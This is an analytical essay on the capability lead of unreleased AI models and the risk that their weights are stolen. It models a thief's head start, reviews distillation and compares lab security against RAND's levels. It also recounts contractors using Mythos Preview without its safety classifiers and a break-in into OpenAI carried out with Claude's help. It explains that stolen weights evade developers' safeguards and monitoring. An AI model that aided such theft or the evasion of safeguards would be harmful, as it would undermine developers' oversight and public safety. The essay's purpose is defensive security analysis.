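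Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by this much by chance about 18% of the time on "The Last Ones" and about 10% of the time on "Cooling Tower". Neither result is convincing alone, but together they are harder to dismiss. AISI's separate set of shorter cyber tasks can't show whether the newer version is better, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time.

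The early version scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Allowing for GPT-5.5's later release date, that put it about three and a half months of ordinary progress behind the version that partners received in April. Anthropic closed that gap in six weeks at most, since staff received the first early version on 24 February. The index has wide error margins, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

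It is less clear whether general ability improved as much. METR estimated the early version's 80% time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by the blogger abstatisticalconsulting, uses the relationship between earlier models' AECI scores and time horizons to predict 4.6 hours for the launched version. If that is right, the launched version could handle tasks about 50% longer. But nobody has measured the launched version's time horizon, and the relationship may not hold for Mythos Preview.

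Developers sometimes release a later version of a model under the same name, which allows a broader comparison. The scores below are from Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Earlier version | Later version | Days between | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023: 126.2 | Jun 2023: 121.9 | 91 | −4.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024: 128.8 | Nov 2024: 129.4 | 191 | +0.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024: 130.0 | Oct 2024: 134.3 | 124 | +4.3 |
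| o1 | Preview, Sep 2024: 135.8 | Dec 2024: 142.7 | 96 | +6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024: 133.1 | Mar 2025: 137.1 | 88 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025: 144.6 | Jun 2025: 145.8 | 66 | +1.2 |

If each pair shares a base model, as the names suggest, further post-training can add anything from almost nothing to about six months of progress at the current rate. It can also make a model worse, if the fall in GPT-4's score is real.

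GPT-4 is the clearest case of a gain that was already present before post-training. On multiple-choice exam questions, its base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%, according to OpenAI's technical report. Post-training helped much more on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5.

Reasoning models are close to the opposite case. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained most of its mathematical ability after pretraining, so its base model would have shown little of that gain, but a checkpoint from halfway through reinforcement learning would have shown a good part of it.

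How much capability arrives after the first usable checkpoint depends on the source of the gain. A better base model improves every checkpoint trained from it, while reinforcement learning adds capability over many checkpoints. Mythos Preview seems to have gained in both ways, from a larger base model and from a substantial improvement in cybersecurity during its last weeks of development. In each case the gain was spread over more than one checkpoint, although Mythos Preview's strongest checkpoints may all have been only a few weeks old.

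### The gain hidden by an unreleased model

The release lag and the size of any step together determine how far an unreleased model is ahead of the public. Suppose that public records follow a line $T(t)$ that rises at a rate *r*. A developer finishes a model on day *t* and releases it after a lag *ℓ*, when it scores *e* points above the line. If the public record on day *t* is on the line, then

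$$\text{hidden gain} = \big[T(t+\ell) + e\big] - T(t) = r\,\ell + e$$

Any excess over trend adds to the gain from steady progress. At 14 ECI points a year, steady progress alone gives 1.6 points over the 42 days from Mythos Preview's first internal use to its partner release, and 4.0 over the 105 days until Fable 5. The largest excess of any reasoning record on the index, also about 1.6 points, would double the 42-day gain to 3.2 but raise the 105-day gain only to 5.6.

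More frequent releases reduce only the part of the gain that comes from the lag. If a company cuts its lag from 105 days to 42, the hidden gain falls by 2.4 points, whether the model is exactly on trend or far above it.

The formula uses the excess measured on the day of release. An excess measured on the day the developer finished the model already includes the effect of the lag, so adding the lag would count it twice. For example, if OpenAI's previewed o3 was as capable as the released model, its lead of 5.9 points over the December 2024 trend already included 4.5 points from the 117-day lag.

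Even then, o3 was only 4.4 points ahead of the best public model, because OpenAI had released o1 three days earlier and o1 was also above trend. By 1 September 2026, however, the best public score was nearly 3 points below the trend, so even a model exactly on trend would have been well ahead of every public model.

For Mythos Preview, the excess is known only in AECI points, which can't be added to ECI points. On Anthropic's own scale, with its earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, the calculation is

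$$13.6 \times \frac{42}{365} + 5.8 \approx 7.4 \text{ AECI points}$$

Nearly four-fifths of that is excess. Divided by the yearly rate, it equals about six and a half months of Anthropic's earlier progress. The formula assumes that the model was finished at the start of the lag, but the early version was weaker than the one Anthropic scored. Anthropic therefore probably held less than 7.4 points on 24 February, and the amount grew as the launch approached.

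### Three release patterns

Gains are least concentrated when a company releases many small updates soon after making them. With a six-week lag and steady progress of 14 points a year, the newest checkpoint is 1.6 points ahead of the public model, and one from two weeks earlier is still 1.1 points ahead. The Opus, GPT-5 and Flash series are among the many examples of companies releasing this way. But a company that updates often may still have a stronger model in reserve. For example, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 while only its partners could use Mythos Preview.

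Gains are more concentrated when they come from a new base model, which is rare. From the end of pretraining until launch, the base model and everything trained from it are ahead of publicly available models, while checkpoints of the previous generation have none of the new gain. GPT-4 fits this pattern best, with about seven months between the end of pretraining and launch and a 13-point lead over GPT-3.5, and Mythos Preview fits it partly.

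Developers seldom disclose which releases share a base model, so it is hard to say how common this pattern is. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pretraining losses, which suggests that they share a base model or use very similar ones. Yet o3 scored 18 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the first GPT-4o, released eleven months earlier, so most of OpenAI's gain in that period evidently came from work done after pretraining. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 suggests that new base models have since become more important.

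Gains are most concentrated when a company keeps a strong model internal and releases weaker models derived from it, for example by distillation. The public sees regular launches, but only the strong model's own checkpoints contain the full gain, and the company may keep using them for months. Because the strong model itself is not released, the company's lead lasts until other public models catch up.

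There is little evidence for this pattern at the frontier. o1 nearly fits, but the full model followed its weaker preview within about three months. Mythos Preview was stronger than the two Opus models Anthropic released after it. abstatisticalconsulting predicts time horizons of 15 and 20 hours for the Opus models and 34 hours for Mythos Preview. But this doesn't show that Anthropic derived either Opus model from Mythos Preview.

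Claude Fable isn't an example either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the newest Fable and Mythos still share one underlying model, so the public version is more restricted but not a weaker derivative.

Meta provides a clearer case. In April 2025, it announced that it had improved Llama 4 Maverick by distilling from a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, and it released Maverick while Behemoth was still in training. This shows that a company can use an unreleased model to improve one it releases. But Maverick scored 133 on Epoch AI's index when the record was 144.6, so the case isn't evidence that Meta was hiding a gain beyond the public frontier.

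## What a thief would gain from an unreleased checkpoint

A stolen model is valuable for as long as the thief has no easier way to get the same abilities. Before launch, there is usually no other way. After launch, the thief could pay for access, but the developer would still see the requests, block dangerous ones and close suspicious accounts. Someone who holds the weights avoids these controls, which remains an advantage until an equally capable open-weight model comes out. On recent figures, a thief who copied a model on the day staff began using it would have roughly four to eight months before such a model appeared, most of it after launch.

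### Why internal models look like prime targets

In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), policy researchers Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney argue for guarding unreleased models. Companies keep their models internal for months, when they can be well ahead of anything public. Training one costs close to $1 billion and takes chips that US export controls are meant to keep from rivals, so stealing a finished model may be more attractive than building one. A rival who wants to lead has to steal it "hot off the GPU racks", because by launch the model is already months old.

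Acharya and Delaney also expect AI to do a growing share of AI research. That would make an internal model far more valuable to a thief and give the developer more reason never to release it. In a companion report, *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, they call such models "a prime target for theft, misuse, and sabotage". In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney describe the theft of unreleased models as the real risk to US interests, while public attention goes to products like ChatGPT.

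The claim about months holds for only some models, since the documented waits run from six weeks to ten months. The size of the lead also varies, so a thief can't count on a large general gain from whichever model is unreleased at the time. Acharya and Delaney's example, OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model, may not have been ahead in anything else. Anthropic's Model 2 was only about a month ahead of Mythos 5 on general ability, and Axios reported that the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

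The cost comparison leaves out two cheaper options. A rival who can't afford a $1 billion training run can wait for an open-weight model or distil a public one. A theft saves such a rival time, so its value depends on how many months it saves.

A country without enough advanced chips to train a frontier model will also struggle to run many copies of a stolen one. It could still run a few copies for hacking or espionage, but automated AI research needs far more computing power, both for the copies and for the experiments they design. Acharya and Delaney argue that China's energy supply and willingness to build at scale could be decisive if it stole a model that automates research. That is the scenario that worries them most, but a shortage of computing power is also the biggest obstacle there, because more electricity doesn't make up for a lack of chips.

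### How long a stolen copy stays ahead

Dates and scores allow a rough test of the claim that a thief has to strike before launch. Suppose a developer releases a model *ℓ* months after it first becomes worth stealing, and open-weight models need another *g* months to match it. Somebody who copies the weights *s* months after that first date has

$$\text{head start} = \ell + g - s$$

months before anyone can download an equally capable model. Every month of waiting costs the thief a month, but a copy taken on launch day still has a head start of *g*.

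OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Epoch AI gives the launch version a score of 126, which Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B passed in July 2024. A thief who copied GPT-4 in August 2022 would therefore have had a head start of about 23 months. The date when Llama passed GPT-4 is uncertain, because GPT-4's score could be several points off in either direction.

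Our 2026 example is Mythos Preview, which was first used internally six weeks before its release to partners. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap between open-weight models and the frontier at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it was about three months at the start of December. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI found in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier.

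| Case | Wait before release | Open-weight catch-up after release | Total head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months |
| 2026 model, general ability | 1.4 months | 3–4 months | 4.4–5.4 months |
| 2026 model, cybersecurity | 1.4 months | 6–7 months | 7.4–8.4 months |

A thief who waited until launch day to steal GPT-4 would have kept about 70% of its head start. The proportion is similar for general ability in 2026 and above 80% for cybersecurity. Acharya and Delaney are right that a thief who wants to be ahead of every paying customer has to steal the model before launch, but one who wants a powerful model that nobody monitors can wait.

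The head start fell from 23 months to about five partly because only GPT-4's is counted from the end of pretraining. Counting the 2026 head start the same way would make it longer, but a thief who stole the checkpoint that early would get only a base model.

The four-month gap may also be too short for this purpose. Epoch AI puts the same gap at 8 points on its index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At 14 points a year, open-weight models would need almost seven months to gain 8 points, and the head start would be more than eight months.

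One developer's models suggest something similar. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its open-weight Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 with a score of 148.2, and Kimi K2.6 in April with 151.6. The errors on these scores are several points wide, so K2.5 may already have been level with GPT-5. Moonshot therefore took between about six and eight and a half months to catch up with GPT-5.

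Open-weight models would take longer to match a stolen checkpoint if it were a step change. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, so a stolen copy could have stayed ahead of open-weight models in that field for more than a year if they had improved only at their usual pace.

The weakest part of all these estimates is the assumption that past gaps predict future ones. A few companies produce the best open-weight models, and the gap would widen quickly if they stopped publishing weights. It could also widen if unreleased models speed up research at the leading companies. A government with its own AI industry would compare a stolen model with the best it already has, including unpublished models. Covino and Delaney cite expert estimates that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind American AI. If so, a stolen American model would stay useful for somewhat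 longer than the table suggests.

### What changes on launch day

Launching a model does little to make its theft less dangerous, because many safeguards are separate from the weights. For example, a thief who took only Claude Fable 5's main model could run it without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. According to RAND, a US research institute, someone with stolen weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". A thief could also train the model further for a particular purpose, and the developer couldn't monitor it or switch it off.

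Launch also puts copies of the weights on many more machines, so the developer has more places to defend. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for data-centre and platform security to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of its safety and security goals, because it was building more of its own data centres. Theft may therefore become more likely at launch, although it also becomes less valuable.

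A simple model shows how these effects compare. Suppose a theft is equally likely on every day until open-weight models catch up, and the loss is proportional to the head start that remains. The share of the expected loss that falls before launch is then

$$1 - \left(\frac{g}{\ell + g}\right)^2$$

With a six-week wait before launch and a four-month catch-up, 45% of the expected loss from theft falls before launch, although those six weeks are only a quarter of the period. If the daily risk of theft doubles at launch, which is an invented figure, the share falls to 29%. For GPT-4, the shares are 52% and 35%. Each day before launch deserves more protection than a day afterwards, but a developer that relaxed its security on launch day would leave about half or more of the expected loss without full protection.

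A single stolen checkpoint would give a thief only a short head start. New record models arrive every couple of months, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. But an undetected intruder could avoid falling behind by taking each new checkpoint as it appeared. A thief could also use the stolen model to build a better one, in which case some of the benefit would outlast the head start.

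An early checkpoint may not be ready to use. A thief who copied GPT-4's base model in August 2022 and needed the same six months of post-training as OpenAI would have finished in February 2023, weeks before the public launch. But some of that work was safety training, which a thief would skip, and the base model already had GPT-4's gains on exams. An early copy of a reasoning model is less useful because much of the model's ability comes from later training.

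Some of the most dangerous versions of a model are never released. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models, lists several kinds that developers keep for their own use. Developers commonly keep "helpful-only" versions, which have no built-in refusals, for staff and for safety tests. They also train some models to behave badly so that researchers can study them, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, to find out what a determined user could achieve. A thief would probably prefer one of these to the public version, and releasing a safer version does not protect them.

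### Distillation as the alternative to theft

After launch, a rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that these Chinese developers extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say this copying, known as distillation, is the core of the companies' AI development and made it considerably faster and cheaper.

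Distillation can start as soon as a model launches. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and the advisory in September, so Moonshot collected that data within four months of launch.

Distillation requires answers from the model, so outsiders normally can't distill an unreleased one. The models that the agencies list for DeepSeek and Moonshot were publicly available, such as GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled the models on its list between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Read literally, this would mean DeepSeek had access to those two models before release. The agencies don't accuse DeepSeek of this, and they may have been thinking of later versions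 of R1 and V3.

Once a model launches, rivals can distill it by training on its answers, so they gain less from stealing its weights. They can't do this before launch, which makes unreleased weights relatively more attractive. Distillation is an imperfect substitute for theft, since open-weight models still trail by several months after years of alleged distillation. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Fable 5's safeguards block many of the answers a rival would want to learn from, though there could be other reasons for that.

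The agencies recommend that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they find. If this works, open-weight models will probably take longer to catch up, and stolen weights will stay valuable for longer. Developers that stop distillation are therefore likely to attract more interest in their weights.

### Break-ins, leaks and unauthorised use

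There seems to be no publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company might not notice a careful theft or might not announce one. The incidents on record involve information about models or the use of models, not possession of the weights.

Acharya and Delaney describe a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models. They also mention a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed information twice in March 2026, first by revealing the existence of Mythos Preview earlier than planned, and later by publishing the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. That code runs on customers' computers and contains no model weights.

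The most serious known case involved Mythos Preview. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August risk report, reported that a few contractors at data-labelling companies gained unauthorized access and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.

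Anthropic could end the unauthorised use quickly because the model was still running on servers it controlled. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes what was probably the same incident, and reports that unauthorised users first reached the model on the day Anthropic opened it to partners. Even a restricted release can give access to people the developer didn't mean to include.

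In September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Getting into a company's systems is much easier than copying its model weights, which are very large files that a security team can guard separately. But if three people with a rival's AI model can get in, a government's hackers presumably can too.

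### How well the companies are protected

RAND's framework divides security for model weights into five levels. Level 1 is enough to deter hobbyists. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. At level 4 it can probably stop most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations. A system at level 5 could plausibly withstand most of the top-priority operations of the very best of those organisations.

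On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that the reviews had placed both companies at level 3 or just below it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

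Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters couldn't verify the report independently. An outside assessment could miss defences that a company keeps secret, but the rating is close to what Anthropic has conceded. According to Faisal, Anthropic's August risk report treats state attackers with previously unknown exploits, and sophisticated insiders, as beyond the scope of its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that standard. Before the newspaper's report, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had also put the leading companies at roughly level 3.

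Level 3 keeps out the thieves who would probably gain least from a stolen checkpoint. A criminal gang could sell or publish the weights, but would struggle to find enough computing power to run a frontier model at scale. A government is more likely to have the chips, and has more use for a few months' lead in hacking or weapons research.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to improve their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes their efforts to recruit from the intelligence services, including OpenAI's reported hiring from the CIA. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of its listed security improvements by 1 July 2027, but accepts that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

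Isolating the most sensitive systems from other networks is one of the strongest protections, but also one of the most disruptive. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that it could do this within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

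Acharya and Delaney doubt that competition will produce enough security. They expect level 5 to be too expensive for any single company, and think strict rules would slow research and put off good staff. Some of the work, such as fixing flaws in widely used software, also benefits rivals who haven't paid for it. They want the government to share intelligence about attackers and help test companies' defences.

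### When protection has to start

Developers can't build strong security during a release lag. A model might be internal for six weeks, while *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that level 5 could take five years of research and development. If a developer waits for test results to show that a new model is exceptional, its weights will already be on systems designed to protect something less valuable. Basic defences therefore have to be in place before training starts.

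OpenAI partly recognises this in its Preparedness Framework, which requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached a "critical" level of dangerous capability, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. Using forecasts allows protection to begin before the capability exists. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that the extra security measures are vague, and that some internal models might never be tested against the threshold.

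Forecasts can fail too, especially those of specific abilities. But a developer knows how much computing power it plans to use, so an unusually large run is a sensible reason to tighten security early. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of one model to allow more security work. Protecting only large pretraining runs would miss a gain like o1's, so developers would need to protect large reinforcement-learning runs as well.

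Developers should restrict access to a model's weights most tightly when they first use it internally. The model is then useful enough to steal, a thief would still get almost the full head start, and relatively few copies exist. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends listing every internal model and giving stronger protection to any that are riskier than the company's best public one. But companies want to use their new models heavily from the first day, and each additional user or automated agent makes strict control harder. A developer could limit this conflict by letting staff send requests to the model while giving hardly anyone access to the weights.

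A stolen copy becomes less valuable when an open-weight model of equal ability arrives, which in 2026 has taken between three and eight months, so launch alone is a poor reason to reduce protection. A developer could compare its older models with each new open-weight release and reduce protection only for the ones that have been matched. Models with unusual skill in hacking would keep their protection longest, as would versions without safeguards, even if the public version had been on sale for months.
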